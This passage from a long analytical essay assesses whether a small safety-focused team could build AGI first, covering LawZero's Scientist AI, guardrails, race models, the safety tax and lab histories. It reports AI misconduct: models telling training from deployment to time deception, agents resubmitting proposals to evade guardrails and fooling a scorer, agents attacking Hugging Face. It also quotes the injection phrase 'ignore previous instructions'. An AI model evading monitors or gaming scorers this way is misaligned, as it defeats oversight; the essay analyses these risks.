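Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the 2026 paper. LawZero's research page describes one, which tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either blanking out part of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy, and after seeing examples they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

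Developers have used blanking during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell blanking from noise might have a clue about whether it is in training, which would help a deceptive system choose when to behave well. The experiment gives some support to LawZero's worries about existing models, but it didn't test Scientist AI.

A donor could learn a lot from a modest experiment in which LawZero trains two models of the same size with the same data and computing power, one in the usual way and one as a Scientist AI. Researchers could then compare how well the models answer factual questions, how often they flatter the questioner, and how well they spot harmful plans. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which researchers continue training an existing language model by the new method. They wouldn't build the real Predictor that way, so good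 results would be only indirect evidence for the full design.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to increase a company's profits, carries it out and repeats. Even if the predictor answers every question honestly and does not itself aim to increase profits, the combined system does, which raises the usual worries about powerful agents acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

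Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't, but reply that the system's goal is then in code people can inspect rather than hidden in the network. They would let the Predictor use tools only for searches and calculations that bring it closer to the right answer to the question at hand. They also say that training must not teach it to use those tools to influence the world.

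This is an improvement, because nobody has to guess what the system is pursuing. But people can read a line of code that tells the system to maximise profits without foreseeing the plans it will lead to, and they would depend on the guardrail to stop the bad ones. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research, and these will need a separate safety argument.

### Guarding something more capable

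A guardrail that understands less than the agent it monitors might not recognise the second AI hidden in the plans for Yudkowsky's malaria cure. *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, a blog post from the AI developer tools company Weights & Biases, gives the project's ultimate goal as guardrails at least as capable as the models they monitor. If LawZero has to match the leading models before it can guard them, building the guardrail is nearly as hard as building the AGI.

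A predictor that accurately estimates its own uncertainty could block any action it can't assess with confidence. This would make even a weak guardrail safe, but developers would be tempted to switch it off if it blocked most of what their agents did. It would be most useful where the agent's work is easy to assess or where people can tolerate many refusals.

An agent can also try more than once. If a guardrail misses one harmful proposal in a thousand and an agent submits a thousand different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. The theorem limits errors that arise by accident in training, but it doesn't limit an agent's ability to find those errors afterwards. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer.

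If an agent's message contains the words "ignore previous instructions", Scientist AI would store them as something that somebody wrote, not as an instruction. The authors expect this to give partial protection against such tricks, but they haven't tested it.

### Whether non-agentic AI is too slow to build

In 2013 Yudkowsky estimated that a goal-free question-answering system would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI, partly because he doubted that such a system could help with design. Those doubts are harder to defend now that language models have acquired a wide range of abilities, including writing programs, largely by learning to predict text. His estimate also only compares the goal-free system with his own route, so a donor can't use it to predict when either system might arrive.

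The objection is stronger as a claim about lost capability. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They consider this high safety tax its central weakness, because decision-makers will have strong reasons to use other systems even if a Scientist AI is safe.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI could in principle recover an ordinary model's predictions with the same data and computing power, because the converted data contain everything in the original text plus labels. They say they haven't verified this in practice. Their argument also doesn't cover the abilities that ordinary models gain from trial and error, since Scientist AI rules out any such training that rewards results in the world. Scientist AI could still learn from proofs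 and from programs that somebody has run.

LawZero also has to convert an enormous amount of text, train the Predictor from scratch, and sometimes average over several sets of explanations to answer one question. This extra work is no reason to expect a 50-year delay, but it makes a small team seem unlikely to overtake the leading developers.

### Whether it would fail when other methods fail

A design weaker than the leading models could still be valuable if it catches what other safety methods miss. Suppose ordinary methods fail to stop a dangerous action 10 per cent of the time and a guardrail fails 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 2 per cent of the time. If the guardrail misses everything the ordinary methods miss, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

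Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods by asking which of seven conditions might make each one fail. They found that three of the methods share almost all their weaknesses: training on human approval, training on an AI's approval, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. These three need few extra resources and fit easily into current training, but all of them might fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, if it behaves differently outside the conditions of its training, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

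They found that Scientist AI avoids these weaknesses. It also seems to avoid "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in many other ways. They were unsure whether it might collude with the agents it guards. They count very advanced or sudden gains in ability as a weakness in their discussion but mark them as unclear in their summary table. They call the whole analysis exploratory.

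Several of the good marks depend on the system having no goals. Dung and Mai reason that a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone, and that removing agency removes the root of misalignment. If LawZero builds such a system, its failures should be fairly independent of those of ordinary methods. But Dung and Mai think goals could still emerge in a sufficiently capable predictor, in which case several of these advantages would disappear together.

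The guardrail's independence from the agents it monitors also depends on which version LawZero builds. According to Weights & Biases, LawZero's early work would start from open-source models. A guardrail built from one of these would have learned from much the same human text as the agents, so it could share their blind spots. Only the more expensive version, trained from scratch on converted data, would have the independence that Dung and Mai describe.

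### Money, staff and aims

LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). That August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) that he could see it growing to 100 within a year and later to well over 300. Also in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia but did not give the amount.

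Most of the funding is recent and public. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September the two governments committed up to C$300 million, which the Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported as secured. LawZero plans to spend it on researchers and computing infrastructure in Canada, and will open an office in Berlin. Dung and Mai had recommended roughly this kind of support, because a public project can accept a safety tax that a company in a race would avoid. The commitment is still small compared with the budgets of the leading developers.

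LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that other companies can attach to their models, not to build AGI before everyone else. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" LawZero would have a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Ramadori said that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, his staff would celebrate.

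This makes LawZero an awkward precedent for the thirty engineers. Governments have funded its research into a different architecture, but the project could succeed without building AGI before others. If its guardrail works, other developers' systems will be easier to control, which would weaken the case for building a rival AGI.

### Four other projects

Other projects take different approaches to making an architecture safe. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, said in its founding statement that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The British research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, a programme to prove mathematically that an AI's actions are safe enough. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel leads OpenCog Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and is designed to run on computers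 that no single company owns. The Thousand Brains Project, based on the ideas of the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, copies what he takes to be the basic workings of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

The details of these four date from 2025 or earlier, so their budgets and plans may have changed.

| Project | Design idea | Evidence | Resources | Aims to be first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
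| LawZero | A predictor without goals, with separate code for actions | A theorem that depends on untested assumptions; no published test of a trained Scientist AI | About 40 staff in July 2026; up to C$300 million committed in September 2026 | No; a guardrail for other models comes first |
| Safe Superintelligence | Develop safety and capability together, with safety ahead; technical design unpublished | No published system or results | About $3 billion raised by late 2025 | It aims straight for superintelligence, though Sutskever said in 2025 that he might release systems gradually |
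| Safeguarded AI | A "gatekeeper" that checks actions against a mathematical model of the world | Theory and early tools | £59 million programme | No; it aims to show that the method works in particular industries |
| OpenCog Hyperon | Neural networks, logic and program search with a shared memory, on a decentralised network | Software and prototypes; no demonstration of general ability close to that of leading models | Partly cryptocurrency; Goertzel's SingularityNET raised about $36 million in 2017 | Yes; Goertzel wants the first AGI to be decentralised |
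| Thousand Brains Project | Many small units that each learn models of objects through movement | Recognition of 77 household objects in simulation | A small non-profit with Gates Foundation support | No; it shares its code openly |

Decentralisation affects who controls an AGI more than whether anyone can control it. It might stop one company from misusing the system, but it could make a dangerous one harder to switch off. Hawkins's argument is closer to Bengio's. He thinks a machine modelled on the neocortex, without the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as hunger and fear, would have no goals unless people gave it some. The objection to Scientist AI would also apply to this machine once somebody put it in charge of choosing actions.

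Of the five projects, Safe Superintelligence is the closest to the thirty engineers' plan. It has raised far more money than the others but has published the least about how its system would work. A donor can examine each of LawZero's assumptions and ask for experiments to test them, but would have to take Safe Superintelligence's design largely on trust.

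## Whether a safer project could arrive in time

To finish first, a safer project has to make up for its safety tax, which is the extra time, extra money or lost performance that comes with a safe design. If, hypothetically, the unsafe route to AGI takes 24 months and safety adds 30 per cent, the safe route takes about 31 months. If the thirty engineers start when the laboratories do and work equally fast, they finish about seven months after them. To finish first, they need a lead of at least that long or outside help, such as a law that slows everyone else down.

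They would probably work more slowly than a laboratory. If they needed 36 months for work that a laboratory does in 24, the same 30 per cent tax would bring them to about 47 months, and they would need a 23-month lead. About 11 months of that lead would be due to the tax, and the other 12 to their being small.

Many researchers call this penalty the alignment tax. The reference page *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system requires no sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, an aligned system can't do anything useful. The page also describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two responses. Developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align. The engineers plan to accept the tax themselves and still finish first.

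### When the tax would be highest

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) measures the safety tax as the ratio of what people have to invest in safety to what they invest in capability. This ratio changes as a technology gets more powerful. Some safety problems have solutions that continue to need little investment. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect a noisy signal with a small loss of efficiency. Other problems keep growing, as in computer security, where each advance gives attackers new ways to break in.

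He expects the ratio to rise and later fall. A weak technology can't do much harm, so it needs little safety work. By the time a technology is mature, people have finished the safety research and only need to apply it. In between, they have to do both, so the tax peaks. For AI, *Safety tax functions* puts the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

If that guess is right, much of the extra work that safety requires comes after the first AGI. The engineers could build a safe AGI before anyone else and still lose their lead afterward to a rival that skips this work.

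A late peak can also make a project look healthier than it is. In the 24-month example, suppose the tax is 10 per cent for the first 20 months of work and 130 per cent for the last four. The total is still about 31 months. But a donor who checks on the project after the first part will find it only two months behind, and the other five months of delay come when the rivals are almost done.

*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reducing the cost of safety by using expensive, very safe agents only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total. If a safe agent cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one and did 1 per cent of the work, total running costs would rise by only 19 per cent. This would make an expensive system affordable to run, but it wouldn't shorten the time needed to build it. Somebody would also have to recognise the dangerous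 tasks in advance, which could be hard, since OpenAI's trouble in July 2026 began in a service for installing software.

### A model of the race

The seven-month figure is based on the laboratories working at a fixed speed, but they can speed up by dropping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition would push them to do so.

In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

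The larger μ is, the more skill matters. A team that drops every precaution gains exactly one point, which is very little if μ is 10 and capabilities range from 0 to 10. If μ is close to zero, the teams differ only in how many precautions they take, and they end up taking none.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

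The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

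s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams goes up.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
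|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak, and that becomes less likely as teams are added. If skill matters a lot, this effect is strong enough to lower the overall risk. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

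### What rivals know about each other

The danger in the table grows as the teams learn more, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The reason is clearest when every team has full information. If the strongest team leads the next by Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by being less safe by at least Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets at most s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, so it holds back only if s is no higher than Δ/e.

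At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A leader who is a full point ahead can be completely safe. When teams are nearly tied, they drop almost all their precautions if they know it, and act as if they were in an average race if they don't.

This result depends on two simplifications, one of which is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. In that model, the risk is lower when every state's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, because some rivals learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. Making capabilities public raises the risk only when a small advantage almost decides the race.

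The other simplification is that teams decide once and never react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Their systems are dangerous only above the threshold. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high they hold back even without a treaty, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

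The leading laboratories do watch and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's set-up is closer to the situation in 2026, and the engineers shouldn't take the 2013 result as a reason to hide how far they have got. (They may have other reasons for secrecy.)

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a little experimental evidence to the mathematical models. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half but carried a growing risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they did not. A later look at the data showed that players took more risks after an opponent had done so, and also when they fell behind. The effect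 of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, but it still gives a donor reason to ask how the engineers would behave in second place.

### Who would enter at all

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would bother to enter a race in which everyone pays for research and only the winner gets a prize. A team that invests x against a rival's investment y wins with probability

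a × x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team could have, and b reflects how hard the research is for it. The team's "competition coefficient" is a divided by its cost per unit of research, minus b. If the teams mainly want to win, and only need to avoid an expected loss, only the team with the highest coefficient invests.

For example, suppose a laboratory has a best chance of 80 per cent and a unit cost of 0.5, the engineers have a best chance of 60 per cent and a unit cost of 1, and b is 0.2 for both. The coefficients are then 1.4 for the laboratory and 0.4 for the engineers. The laboratory invests 1.4 and has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI. The engineers invest nothing, because they would lose money on anything they spent.

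The engineers could succeed if the laboratory cares more about profit than about winning, because it would then spend less. With these numbers, the laboratory would invest 0.375 and the engineers 0.025, giving the engineers a 2.5 per cent chance of success.

Naudé and Dimitri find their result encouraging because they expected perhaps half a dozen serious contenders at most, and fewer teams should mean less pressure to cut corners. The result is bad news for the engineers, who would enter with poor odds. They could still enter where the model's teams would stay out, because donors can pay for a project that is expected to lose money.

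### A team that won't trade away safety

The 2013 model also assumes that every team cuts its precautions whenever that benefits it. The engineers would instead keep s at 1, which means total safety. With two teams at μ = 2 and full enmity, each knowing only its own capability, the risk was 33 per cent. If one team keeps s at 1 and the other plays as before, the careful team wins a quarter of the races instead of half. The risk of disaster stays at 33 per cent, because the careful team's wins are safer but its less careful rival wins more often, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

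The risk is much lower, about 4 per cent, if the other team knows about the commitment and responds to it, because that team can then take more precautions of its own. So the engineers might reduce the risk by committing themselves publicly, even if they lost more often than they won.

But this good news depends on the assumption that any team can be safe if it is willing to go more slowly. The engineers reject this because they think the laboratories' design is dangerous whatever precautions its makers take. In the same example, if the rival's system always causes a disaster and its makers don't slow down for safety, the careful team wins one race in eight and the other seven end in disaster. Someone who agrees with the engineers about the laboratories' design should therefore be more worried about the engineers' chances than the original model implies.

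Two of the model's other assumptions fit the engineers badly. It gives all teams the same enmity, but the engineers should be happy to see anyone succeed safely. It also draws every team's capability from the same range, which makes a team of thirty people as likely to be the strongest as OpenAI.

### The case against theory first

Safety research could speed up a safer project instead of delaying it. People at the Singularity Institute made roughly this claim to Fox and Sotala before the pair's January 2013 critique, arguing that safety research settles basic design questions that every AGI builder has to answer, and that everyone else was working from hopelessly misguided principles.

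Fox and Sotala didn't believe a safer project could arrive in time. The institute was ahead on the theory of safety because almost nobody else was working on it, but that gave it no lead in building anything. A team that will try any imperfect technique that works has a decisive advantage over one that waits for a theory. Even a finished theory would leave a great deal of engineering to do, with many rough compromises. As an example, they pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly intelligent agent, from which researchers had built only toy systems. Since the compromises would weaken the proof of safety, the theorists would need the same stopgap protections as everyone else.

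Yudkowsky defended the high standard by replying that the cruder methods had no real chance of working. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the theorists could finish in time.

Events since then have supported Fox and Sotala's view on speed. The strongest systems of 2026 are very large neural networks trained with methods that their developers only partly understand, and no theory-first project has produced anything competitive. The engineers would have a better reply if they planned to train neural networks too, as LawZero does, because they could then use much of what the rest of the field has learned.

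### Leads and resources in 2026

Measured leads in AI are short. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to a 29 May 2026 analysis by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

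A four-month lead would allow a safety tax of at most 17 per cent on a 24-month project before followers caught up. The true lead may be longer. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests may exaggerate it because outside companies host open models poorly. An eight-month lead would allow a tax of up to 33 per cent, slightly more than the 30 per cent in the example.

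However, the closed laboratories hold this lead, so it helps only if one of them adopts the safe design. Because the gap is short, the engineers can start by downloading a model that is only a few months old. They lose that advantage if their architecture has to be trained from scratch on specially prepared data, as the full version of LawZero's does.

The difference in money is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). LawZero's public funding of up to C$300 million is less than one part in 2,400 of that. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the companies' figure covers a single year's spending on buildings and equipment, most of which will serve customers rather than train the next model, while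 LawZero's is a total that pays for researchers as well as computers. But if only 1 per cent of the companies' spending went towards building AGI, it would still be more than 24 times LawZero's public funding.

How much this matters depends on how performance grows with computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which teams divide their computing power between performance and safety. In its illustrative case, performance grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. A team with a hundredth of its rival's computing power would then reach a tenth of its rival's performance and, under the model's rule for who wins, have a 9 per cent chance of winning. If the team also used half its computing power for safety, its chance would fall to about 7 per cent, so most of its handicap comes from the lack of resources and only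 a little from the safety work.

A big enough subsidy would solve this. Jensen and colleagues found that a safe outcome becomes almost certain if one developer gets computing power so cheap that nobody else can compete, because that developer can then stop worrying about speed. No government has offered a safety project a subsidy that large, and a smaller one can make the race more dangerous.

### Getting others to switch

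The engineers don't need to finish first if they can persuade the laboratories to adopt their design by demonstrating a small system. This is Christiano's other response to the tax. They would improve the safer design until developers with no special interest in safety preferred it.

For that to work, a laboratory must be able to adopt the design without much delay when it has to choose. In the 24-month example, a laboratory that switches on the first day loses seven months. After 18 months, it has six months left on the unsafe route and 31 on the safe one if none of its work carries over, so switching would delay it by 25 months. If its existing work covered half of the safe route, the delay would be about ten months. A safer architecture that can use the same chips, text and software is therefore worth more than a slightly better one that can't, and a demonstration this year is worth more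 than a stronger one in two years.

A safer architecture must also do the work that customers pay for, which now includes acting as an agent for hours at a time, so matching the leading models at answering questions would not be enough. Sometimes customers want safety as part of the product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they performed well but weren't safe. In such a market the tax is close to zero or even negative. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face may lead buyers of AI agents to demand safety too. But customers mostly punish failures they have already seen, so their pressure may not prevent the failure that worries the engineers, which might happen only once.

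The advantage also has to last. If Cotton-Barratt is right about when the extra cost peaks, a design that adds 5 per cent to the cost of 2026 models could add far more at the first stage beyond human ability, when a developer would gain most by switching back.

Others could partly compensate a developer for choosing a safer design. Naudé and Dimitri recommend that governments buy advanced AI only if its makers build in certain constraints. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on technology races between great powers, describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a rival that gives up a dangerous technology. Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

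Better safety research might help even if nobody switched architectures. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms are more likely to be able to restrain each other when the safety threshold rises faster. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance.

How much extra the laboratories would voluntarily spend on a safer design is uncertain, but Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks gives a rough idea. Six weeks is about 6 per cent of a 24-month project, so a safer design that performed as well and cost 5 per cent more would be within what Anthropic has already accepted. If it cost 30 per cent more, a law would probably have to require most of the extra spending, or a customer would have to pay for it.

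## The costs and dangers the project would add

The project can do harm even if it never overtakes the laboratories. The thirty engineers could build an unsafe AGI. Rivals could copy their results without the safety parts, or hurry because they had one more competitor. People could become less cautious because somebody claimed to have a safe design. The project would take staff and money from other work, and if it succeeded, the engineers might end up with more power than anyone should have.

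Most of the evidence comes from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were founded partly on the same reasoning, that AGI is coming and is dangerous, so careful people should lead its development. None of the three set out to build a radically different architecture, so their history is evidence about what happens when a careful group joins a race, but not about whether a new design is safe.

### An unsafe AGI of its own

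Yudkowsky once planned to build an AI that he later thought would have killed him. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 proposal. He had no code ready to run, but he had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that he had been making one. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but had not stopped.

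One reason he gives is that he hadn't really felt that failure was possible. The other is that an AGI researcher loses a lot of status by admitting to not being ready to write code. He suspected that other researchers had trouble imagining their own error killing everyone, though they could easily imagine a rival beating them. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

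Nobody built the 1997 design, so we have only Yudkowsky's own judgment of it. His account is better evidence of how a founder can miss such a mistake, since he was already thinking about AI safety for part of that time. One reader asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. A donor could ask the engineers which of their own designs they have abandoned, and why.

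Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader objection in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because an AI doesn't absorb the preferences of the people around it, and modern techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing this would normally take a lot of trial and error, and they think humanity has no room for error. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl. Those operators neglected their safety manuals, but physicists understood the reactor well enough to write them, and nobody could write such a manual for today's AI.

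This is a strong objection to a team that plans to train the usual kind of model with more care. It applies less directly to the thirty engineers, who agree that the usual techniques fail and propose to use others, but most of it still holds. A new architecture would have no operating history, and if its parts were large neural networks, the engineers might understand those networks no better than anyone else does. Before the system is powerful enough to be dangerous, they would have to explain why it will do what they intend. The objection is much weaker against a small demonstration that couldn't hurt anyone if it went wrong.

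The engineers could also adopt Yudkowsky's rule of not running a dangerous system until they know it is safe. That would remove most of this harm for as long as they followed the rule. Two of the three laboratories made written promises of restraint, which provide some evidence of how well laboratories keep such promises.

### Three laboratories

An early form of the reasoning behind DeepMind appears in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. One commenter, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg, thought that anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He warned Yudkowsky about doing the safety work first: "I think it's unlikely that you'll be first." The other reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan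 leads to a good outcome.

Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay critical of all three laboratories, describes the merger as a move towards research that Google could sell. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that by early 2026 Hassabis was suggesting that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

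Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

The same charter includes a promise meant to prevent a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

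The thirty engineers might hope to be the project that OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with and assist. But OpenAI would decide whether their values were good enough, whether they were close enough to building AGI, and what help to give. The promise also takes effect late. By the time a rival has an even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI may believe it has the same chance, and its investors will have funded it to build AGI first.

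OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had arranged its incentives to favour a good outcome. But OpenAI has treated its rivals more as an ordinary company would. Clark reports in *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that it asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing Anthropic and xAI, and points out that investors used to avoid backing competing companies anyway. The request didn't break the promise, which applies only near AGI, but a company that expected to help a safer rival one day would have some reason not to cut off that rival's funding.

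In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which omits the charter's promise to step aside and help a competitor. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds. Such cooperation is a much smaller sacrifice than helping a competitor finish first.

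OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine years, by Gioino's count (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). The 2024 version says that AGI should benefit all of humanity and doesn't mention safety (Willison, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, 2026).

Some of the original controls still work. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). However, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from late 2026, reports that nine of the eleven directors of the non-profit that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board.

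Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic defends staying at the frontier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which PC Gamer quotes in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study how to make AI safe.

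In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it couldn't put adequate protections in place first, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

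Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He said they were meant to create a shared understanding of the risks and to produce habits that regulators could later build on. But a commenter on that piece reported that Anthropic employees had described the policy, in almost every conversation about it, as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

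Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge is very close to its case for being at the frontier. If the world is safer with a careful developer in front, then any promise that might make that developer lose its place looks harmful once a less careful one is close behind. The engineers would face the same temptation. Even if they wrote Yudkowsky's rule into their founding documents, their reasons for starting the project could give them reason to break it a year before a rival's expected launch.

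### Whether the race needed them

Adding a competitor can make the others hurry, although in some race models it can also make them more careful. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic arguably sped up AI development, since each led to the next. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Each new laboratory brought in more money and gave the others another rival to watch. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 convinced Bengio, and presumably many investors, that the field was much further along than they had assumed. Google merged its laboratories less than five months later.

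Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack.

On the other side, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, before OpenAI had built its first GPT model. Chips were getting faster anyway, and several large companies had plenty of data. Some company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years, and it might have had no safety committee or plan for dangerous capabilities. GovAI credits safety frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

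The frameworks had a large gap, though. Altman said in September 2026 that the frameworks had focused on the release of finished models rather than on what happens during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

We can't know what would have happened without the three laboratories, but I think both sides are partly right. The laboratories probably brought powerful AI forward by some unknown amount, and they probably took more care than the most likely alternatives would have. The lost time can't be recovered, but a company can withdraw its promises, as Anthropic did, although the laws may last longer.

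A project that started with thirty engineers and no product would be too small to frighten anyone into training faster, so this harm would be slight unless the project did well. It would be worst if the engineers announced that they were close to AGI while a larger laboratory could still overtake them.

### Copying the useful half

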